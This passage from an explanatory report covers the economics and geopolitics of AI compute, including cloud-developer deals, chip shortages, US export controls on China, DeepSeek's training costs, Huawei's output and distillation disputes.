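Nadella was therefore worried about Microsoft's partner OpenAI as well as Google, which he called Microsoft's main AI competitor, as People Matters reported. He also testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. Microsoft also had a financial motive, as a January 2023 memo to its board projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion.

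### Deals between developers and cloud companies

A developer that wanted to train a frontier model needed far more compute than its sales could pay for. Cloud companies had the compute, and they wanted good models to offer their customers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, examined the three largest deals. Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Google had committed $2.55 billion to Anthropic, nearly all of it during 2023.

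In return, the cloud companies received equity and, in some cases, a share of revenue. The developers got discounted compute and agreed to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The FTC's staff called this circular spending and thought it might reduce an investor's potential losses. For example, a cloud company might invest $4 billion and require the developer to spend $3 billion of it on the company's servers. If providing that service costs the company $1.5 billion, it earns back $1.5 billion, so its $4 billion stake has a net cost of $2.5 billion.

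These deals let developers grow much faster than their revenue, but also made it harder for them to leave their cloud provider. The FTC's staff warned that contracts and technical differences could raise the cost of switching. They also warned that the cloud companies, which were all building their own models, had access to confidential information about their partners' technology.

Other rivals had to find money and chips in the same months. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023, and Musk announced xAI in July. Inflection AI, a startup with its own chatbot, raised $1.3 billion in June from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

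That outcome fits the idea that researchers prefer to work at companies with more chips, because they need chips to test their ideas. But Inflection had also struggled to turn its chatbot into a business, and its researchers might have left anyway. The FTC's staff listed access to engineers as something to watch, but did not find that the deals had drawn engineers away from other companies.

A developer can also use the revenue from one model to pay for the next. In 2023 revenue mattered less than outside investment, but sales helped persuade investors, and a developer would lose sales if customers switched to a better product.

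### The release race

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly customers switch models, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every developer. A buyer can switch models by changing one line of code. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and the typical loss over the first year was about 96%. Newer models from rival developers took around four fifths of the lost share, while price cuts explained almost none of it. The loss in dollars was much smaller, because total spending on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year. A model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but showed no measurable decline in translation.

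Zhang and colleagues explain these losses with a standard model of consumer choice. If prices are equal, the market share of developer i is

share of i = e^(θkᵢ) / (A + Σ e^(θkⱼ))

Here k is the capability of a developer's model in standard deviations, and the sum runs over all developers of closed models, whose parameters are not public. A is the appeal of open models, which anyone can download and run, and θ measures how much buyers care about capability. The estimated θ is 2.74, so a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a model's sales relative to a rival's by about 15. The best available models improved by roughly one standard deviation a year.

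Under the formula, each developer would rather pull ahead of its rivals, or save money and fall behind for a while, than keep pace with them. For example, suppose a developer is level with its competitors and has 27% of the market. If it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, which is about three and a half months of progress, its share rises to 46%. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14%. A developer that spends half its time ahead and half behind therefore averages 30%, more than one that always stays level.

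Zhang and colleagues simulated a game between two equal developers to see how often firms would then release models. In the game, research moves the frontier forward every month, and each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or keeps selling its old one. The table shows the results for different release costs, each given as a percentage of the whole market's annual revenue. The last column shows the number of releases that would be best for developers and buyers together.

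| Cost of a release | Releases per developer a year | Changes of lead a year | Releases if the two colluded | Best for developers and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4 |

The two developers never release in the same month. Matching a rival's new model would not put a developer ahead, so it waits until the frontier has moved and then releases a better model. At costs between 1% and 3%, no such pattern is stable, because each developer keeps wanting to change its plan in response to the other's.

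Competing developers release more often than colluding ones because some of the reward for a release comes at the other's expense. When a developer with 27% of the market wins new business, and open models and other alternatives hold 19%, the formula implies that the part it takes from other closed-model developers is

(1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.74

The remaining 26% comes from open models and the other alternatives. Under the study's main assumption about pricing, 0.74 is also the ratio of the profit rivals lose to the benefit buyers get without paying for it. Because buyers gain more than rivals lose, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little in capability, which is the opposite of what Loury found for patent races. Their calculation covers profits, buyers' gains and the cost of compute, but not accidents or misuse, so it has no bearing on the danger Armstrong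 and colleagues modeled.

By these estimates, a developer that stopped releasing models alone would lose about nine tenths of its market share within a year. If all closed-model developers stopped together, they would at first lose about 4% of their share a month to open models. That figure depends on open models continuing to improve at the frontier's pace without more advanced models to learn from, which seems doubtful.

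The data are good evidence that buyers on this marketplace abandon old models quickly and that rivals' newer models take most of the business. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of any single release, because comparable models arrive so often that their effects overlap. A model's share fell by 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, but it also fell by 21% in the rare four-week periods without one.

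The simulated game also matches the market only partly. Leading developers release about four to six frontier models a year, but the game produces that number only if a release costs less than 1% of annual revenue, and nobody outside the companies knows the cost that precisely. In the game, the leader changes several times a year, but on OpenRouter, Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, and its typical frontier release came one week after a rival's.

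OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch between models. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT on their phones. They also begin in February 2024, so they cannot show what drove companies in the winter of 2022, when there were few good chatbots to switch to. At most they suggest that executives who feared losing customers quickly were right.

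### Why money could not buy chips at once

All of these companies needed Nvidia's data-center hardware. Nvidia sold $3.6 billion of it in the quarter that ended in January 2023 and $18.4 billion a year later, about five times as much, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. The later quarter's sales exceeded those of the first two quarters of the fiscal year combined, even though US export controls had cut sales to China. Large cloud providers accounted for more than half of that quarter's sales. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 63% to 76% over the year, as one would expect when demand exceeds supply, though Nvidia also credited cheaper components.

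Demand still exceeded supply in September 2023. Mark Liu, the chairman of TSMC, blamed a lack of capacity for CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's form of advanced packaging, which is a late step in manufacturing. "It's not the shortage of AI chips," he said. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023) reported that TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs and that Liu expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half.

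Advanced packaging joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC places them side by side on a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires, then mounts the assembly on a base. According to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*, large data-center chips could hardly reach the memory speeds they need without this packaging.

A rough calculation shows why memory speed matters. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a chip has to read all of them to produce one token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to produce 56 tokens a second for a single user, while its processor could do the arithmetic for more than 16,000. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once, but a chip with ordinary memory would still spend most of its time waiting for data.

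TSMC makes the processors on production lines that also make chips for phones and personal computers, so it could shift some of that capacity to AI. Packaging capacity was scarcer because it had served a small market and demand suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Processors can't be used without packaging, so the smaller of the two capacities limited the number of finished chips. TSMC had to install new packaging equipment, and customers could not speed this up much by offering to pay more.

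Waiting times peaked in 2023. UBS estimated that the wait for an H100 fell from as long as 11 months to three or four months by February 2024. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity also fell, to $16.1 billion in January 2024, which the company attributed to shorter lead times for some components. The H100 shortage thus eased sooner than the year and a half Liu had forecast, but the shortage of packaging as a whole lasted longer. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to do so again in 2025, yet its executives still described supply as tight, partly because customers were ordering more than in 2023 and partly because Nvidia's next chips needed larger packages.

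During a shortage, one developer's order also reduces what its competitors can buy. Suppose two developers want 50,000 chips each and only 80,000 are available. If they share equally, each gets 40,000. If one orders 60,000 first, the other gets only 20,000. The first then has three times as much compute as the second, for 50% more money than an equal share would have cost. Chip designers faced the same problem one step up the supply chain. TechPowerUp relayed a report by DigiTimes Asia that TSMC had set aside an extra 10,000 packaging wafers for Nvidia when TSMC's lines were full. At roughly 30 chips to a wafer, that is enough for about 300,000 H100s, and Nvidia's competitors could not use those wafers. An early order leaves rivals with less supply whatever the buyer intends, but there is little public evidence that anyone ordered mainly for that purpose.

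### Rivalry or customer demand

Companies may have bought some of their chips in 2023 simply to meet customer demand for chatbots, rather than to race each other. A free product with 100 million users requires a lot of inference, and Nvidia attributed its growth to demand from software companies, consumer internet services and industries such as finance and healthcare.

Demand from existing customers cannot explain all of this spending on compute, though. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment even earlier. Inflection planned its cluster when it had very little revenue. The pattern continued on a larger scale in 2025, when OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on compute for research and $8 billion on inference, of which $4.5 billion was for paying users, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Zhang and colleagues.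 Serving paying users therefore took less than 30% of the combined total.

But a company without rivals would also spend money on future products if it expected people to buy them, and Microsoft's $92 billion projection shows that it did expect this. The two explanations also overlap, since a customer who will leave for a better model adds to both demand and rivalry. Most likely, customers made the potential revenue large in 2023, and rivals made companies hurry to win it. Google's code red is the best evidence that rivals had this effect, because its managers acted within weeks of a competitor's launch, months before the reports about Samsung.

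Separating rivalry from customer demand would require cases in which a rival's position changed but customers' needs did not. If a company raised its chip orders after a competitor's release, with no change in its own sales forecasts, that would suggest rivalry. It would also suggest rivalry if a leader slowed down when its closest competitor fell behind, as Harris and Vickers's model predicts, because a company that was only serving customers would carry on as before. Board papers could show whether a company expected an investment to pay off even if competitors stood still. Records of how the chips were used would also help, because a company that buys chips for its customers should have few idle and most running inference. Cloud companies have this information, along with the date of every order, but they do not publish it.

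## 2022 to 2026: export controls, industrial policy and the US–China contest

On October 7, 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US government barred sales of the best AI chips to China. The ban had therefore already closed part of the market when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's hardware in 2023. The companies were competing for customers, while the US government wanted to stay ahead of China in computing power and the Chinese government wanted to stop depending on American suppliers.

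### Why governments care about a lead

An army can use a general model to search satellite images for targets, plan supply routes or steer drones. An intelligence agency can use it to translate and sort far more intercepted messages than its staff could read. A model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding flaws that let an attacker break in. Governments also want the economic growth from AI, partly because a richer country can afford a stronger military.

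A six-month lead in AI matters little if the country behind simply gets the same abilities six months later. The fear that a lead could become permanent comes from the old idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, and two countries reach that point six months apart. In those six months, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old speed. The follower then speeds up too and still trails by six months, but its weapons and cyberattack tools are now behind by what used to be five years of progress. The lead becomes permanent if the leader uses it to stop the follower, for example by disabling its data centers, or if the follower never gets the speedup because it lacks chips.

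### A finish line or a long competition

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI far more capable than people would bring a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to build it before China did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all people to require millions of chips. If China could not get them, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have it for a while, and they might turn that head start into a lasting lead.

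The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees about what decides such contests. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he concluded that the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread a general technology through their whole economy, whoever had invented it. Germany led in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many more ordinary engineers, who brought new machine tools into its factories. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also expect adoption to take decades, because organizations change slowly. If they are right, there is no point at which one country wins, and a few months' lead in the best model matters much less than schools, electricity and companies willing to reorganize.

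History can't settle whether the leader in AI could win the contest outright, because no earlier technology could do research or help install itself. An AI agent that learns a company's software in an afternoon may spread much faster than machine tools did. But an outright win would also depend on the leader keeping its methods secret and acting quickly, and so far rivals have matched most new models within months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that expected to lose everything would probably sabotage the leader's data centers first.

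How much rivals spend in a contest depends on the gap between first and second place, and that gap is far larger on the finish-line view. Official policy mixes the two views. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, though much of the plan concerns adoption and exports. A month later, China's State Council set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Both views give governments a reason to want chips, since running models for a whole economy also takes a lot of compute.

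### Four years of chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls that bar sales of chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries or require a license for them. It rates a chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the number of bits makes chips comparable at different levels of precision. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

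| Date | What a seller could send to China without a near-certain refusal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with a TPP below 4,800, or with links to other chips slower than 600 gigabytes per second | Nvidia designed the H800, an H100 with slower links |
| October 2023 | Chips with a TPP below 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area | The H800 became illegal to sell, and Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 |
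| April 2025 | No H20s without a license | Nvidia stopped selling them in China |
| July 2025 | H20s again, under license | Beijing discouraged companies from buying them |
| January 2026 | Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, case by case | The more powerful H200 qualified, but few reached China |

Nvidia twice designed a chip to fit just inside the limits, and each chip kept a useful capability that the limits didn't restrict. The H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed. The H20 is much weaker at arithmetic, but its memory is faster than the H100's. By a rough calculation, an H20 would produce 67 tokens a second for a single user of a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 56 for an H100. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training more than inference, just before developers began to use far more compute to let models reason at length.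 In December 2024, BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for advanced chips in most of the world. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. On May 13, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule. It also warned that day that companies using certain Huawei chips risked criminal penalties, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.

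Trade bargaining explains some of the reversals that followed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume chip sales to get China to restart shipments of crucial materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. It had sold no H20s there in the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. On December 8, President Trump offered to allow sales of the H200 instead, for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

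The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that offer into effect. AMD's MI325X falls just under the limits of 21,000 and 6,500, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips far exceed them. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

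The US government then approved more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). This time Beijing was holding them up. By mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. The sales figure and the Hong Kong count are hard to reconcile, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stored chips as sales in that quarter, or the count is too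 high.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send such chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this by requiring a license to supply chips to any data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never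 enforced.

"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these chips could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, nearly as many as Google used to train PaLM. A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power at one site to train a frontier model of 2022, but not nearly enough to train one of 2026. Data centers in a linked network count as one, so splitting the rental among several sites avoids the limit only if the sites are not linked. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

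### Less capacity and more reason to build it

The contest model gives a state one reason to restrict a rival's access to chips. In the model, unequally matched rivals both spend less, so the restricting state saves money as well as winning more often. It wins two thirds of the time if controls make the rival's money half as effective, and ten times out of eleven if they make it a tenth as effective.

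But the model treats effectiveness as fixed, although a country can spend money to change it. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's most advanced AI chip, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and Huawei would have to charge less than $6,000 to match it. Few Chinese companies would choose Huawei if they could buy freely from Nvidia. Export controls shift their orders to Huawei, much as a very high tariff would, and so give it the revenue and practice it needs to improve.

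People who follow the industry disagree about which effect is larger. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years while local companies grew. Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, but restricting Nvidia's sales there does help its Chinese competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* took the opposite position, warning that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. This was a worst case, because under the 50% cap Nvidia could send three million only after delivering six million in the United States, which is more than the 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds that it sold in 2025.

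Beijing's actions in 2026 are stronger evidence than either argument. Chinese companies were short of compute, and the United States offered them a good chip, the H200, but the Chinese government kept most of the shipments out. It evidently valued a protected market for Chinese chips more than several hundred thousand H200s. China had also been subsidizing chipmaking for years before 2022, so the controls strengthened an existing policy, and lifting them would probably not end it.

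### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. Many readers associated R1 with the $5.6 million training cost reported for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many chips.

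The figure was accurate, but it covered only V3's final training. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s and assumed a rent of $2 per hour, which comes to $5.576 million. The technical report stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The rule for training compute supports the claim. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

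6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by the chip-hours gives an average speed of about a third of the H800's 16-bit maximum, which is believable. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 10% to 23% of research compute at OpenAI and MiniMax. If the same was true of DeepSeek's V3, developing it cost between $24 million and $56 million in compute alone. DeepSeek also owned its chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that it had spent $1.6 billion on servers. That estimate rests on unnamed sources, but even at $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s used for V3 would have cost about $60 million.

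V3 was still very good for its cost. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took more than eleven times as much compute and was no better on most tests. But Llama was easy to beat on compute because it used all of its parameters for every token. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven to ten months older than V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was about a fifth as much, while the usual threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would have cut the cost by about half in that time.

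DeepSeek found some of its savings because of the controls. To make up for the H800's slow links, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. A shortage can lead to better methods without being solved by them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. In 2025 it was still running most of its inference on Western hardware, and using Huawei's chips for training had delayed its next model, according to SemiAnalysis. Several American companies had ten times as many chips as DeepSeek, and with its methods they would have trained a better model.

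### Huawei's chips and the Horinger data center

Production estimates for 2026 do not support a Huawei executive's claim in August 2025, reported by Geopolitechs, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap in computing capacity at roughly 25 times. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented.

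High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Half of the 1.5 million chips will use slower memory instead. About a third will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese factories can supply enough for only 240,000 chips, or 16%. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and if Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

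As Chinese memory production grows, the limit will shift to the processors. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its best chipmaker, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips with very fast links, 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. That helps with large models but uses more of China's scarce chips. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

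Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. To measure it, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs, since a building's cooling limits how much power its computers can use. They found four densely cooled buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and judged that three were running, based on signs such as blurred fan blades and a plume of vapor. They used Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened to estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips.

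The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 because outsiders can't see which chips are in the racks. Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's other data center regions and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

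Electricity does not limit the site. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, see this as a way for China to narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's equipment draws 170 megawatts. That is about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling, more than the 1,700 watts that an actual H100 needs with cooling included, but China has enough power to make up for the lower efficiency. At the same rate, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would draw less than 2 gigawatts. China's data centers have a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. More power stations would therefore not close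 the gap in chip supply, since China already has over 40% as much data center capacity as the United States, while its main AI chip designer supplies less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

A single site is an imperfect measure of a country's computing capacity, because developers can spread work over several sites and Chinese companies also have imported, smuggled and rented chips. But the largest training runs need many chips close together, and the gap between the Chinese and American sites is large. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

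### The dispute over distillation

Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than these numbers would suggest. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model must attempt a hard problem many times before it finds a solution worth learning from. Distillation trains the model directly on the stronger model's solution, so the developer does not have to repeat the computation used to find it.

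DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly by R1. Nobody objected, because DeepSeek owned both R1 and the method. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 73% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning.

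American companies object when others distill their models, that is, train new models on their output. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use both restrict using a model's output to build a competitor. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is mostly that Chinese companies distill American models without permission and on a large scale.

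There is less agreement about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. Reuters quoted an American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason they have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better algorithms, such as DeepSeek's, which it published in detail, are clearly another. Distillation does not replace chips, because a student model also needs a strong base model and a good deal of compute of its own. But it makes following much cheaper than leading, which, by the logic of Harris and Vickers's model, keeps followers in the race. It may also reduce what the leader can earn from its spending.

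Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, noted that Washington and the American developers acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once in November 2026. If the gap between Chinese and American models widens over the next year, it will be hard to tell which of these measures caused it.

### Permits, land and public money

Governments can also help their own companies build faster. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures, and an executive order issued the same day directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centers that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order also opened federal land to these data centers, as the Biden administration had begun to do in January. The Department of Energy picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. These measures cost the government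 little and target lead times, which money alone shortens only slightly.

The Gulf states have capital and energy but need American permission to buy chips, which gives Washington leverage. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, had already joined Stargate, OpenAI's privately financed data center program. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. If each chip counts as one B300, worth about 2.5 H100s, each company's allowance is slightly larger than all of Horinger.

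The European Union relies more on public money. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five gigafactories using chips like the B300 would together have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

Private spending is far larger. Companies' capital expenditure on AI is near $1 trillion a year worldwide, so they spend €20 billion in little more than a week. The CHIPS Act of 2022, the largest American subsidy program for chipmaking, provided $52.7 billion over five years, less than companies spend on AI in three weeks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the result in a dataset of about 500 systems that Epoch AI maintains. In 2019, companies owned about 40% of the computing capacity in the dataset, and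 the leading system was Summit, at a US government laboratory. By 2025 the companies' share was 80%. The performance of the leading private systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading public ones by a factor of 1.9. At those rates, a private system that matched a public one in 2019 would be about eight times as powerful six years later.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and companies disclose less than universities about what they own, so the true private share may be even higher. In the same data, the United States has 75% of capacity and China has 15%, though Chinese owners disclose even less. Customers can also rent capacity in other countries, so its location does not determine who uses it.

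Companies finance the AI build-out, with governments contributing only a minor share. Governments influence it mainly through what they allow or forbid, which has changed who gets the chips far more than how many are made. One decision in Beijing kept some 600,000 chips in a warehouse, and one BIS rule determines whether a data center in Malaysia can keep its largest customers.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

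Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few days later, American companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further the next day, saying that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

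Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention that agreement. Xi and President Biden set a precedent for it in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise about all military decisions would cover far more and be much harder to check, because an inspector cannot tell from outside whether an officer considered a model's recommendation or just approved it.

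The Shenzhen meeting took place on November 19, the day the rule on rented chips came into force. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would strain the improved relations, but the curbs did not stop the meeting. The agreements so far concern communication and the use of weapons, and neither side has had to give up any computing power. Both governments are still trying to get more chips than the other or to need fewer of the other's. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought farm trade was much easier to settle than AI or chip exports.

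The intensity of the rivalry can change. The United States has tightened, loosened and again tightened its export controls within two years, often in exchange for something unrelated to AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity increases safety even if nobody gives up any capability, so better relations could be worth having even without a deal on chips. China's drive for self-sufficiency looks much harder to bargain away, because it continued even when the United States offered what China had been asking for. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and foreign data centers that rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies need their licenses by mid-February.

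## 2024: the first detailed estimates of physical limits

By the summer of 2024, buyers no longer waited most of a year for an H100, but the compute used in the largest training runs was still growing about fourfold a year. Earlier forecasters had mostly asked when developers would run out of money. In August, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined when electricity, chips, training data or time would run out.

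For each of the four, Epoch AI projected what would be available in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could put into a single training run, and converted the result into FLOP. Many of the inputs were informed guesses, so Epoch gave each a range and ran a simulation that drew values at random. The ranges in the table cover the middle 80% of the simulation's results.

| Limit in 2030 | What one run could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
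|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays during training | two to nine months of computing | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

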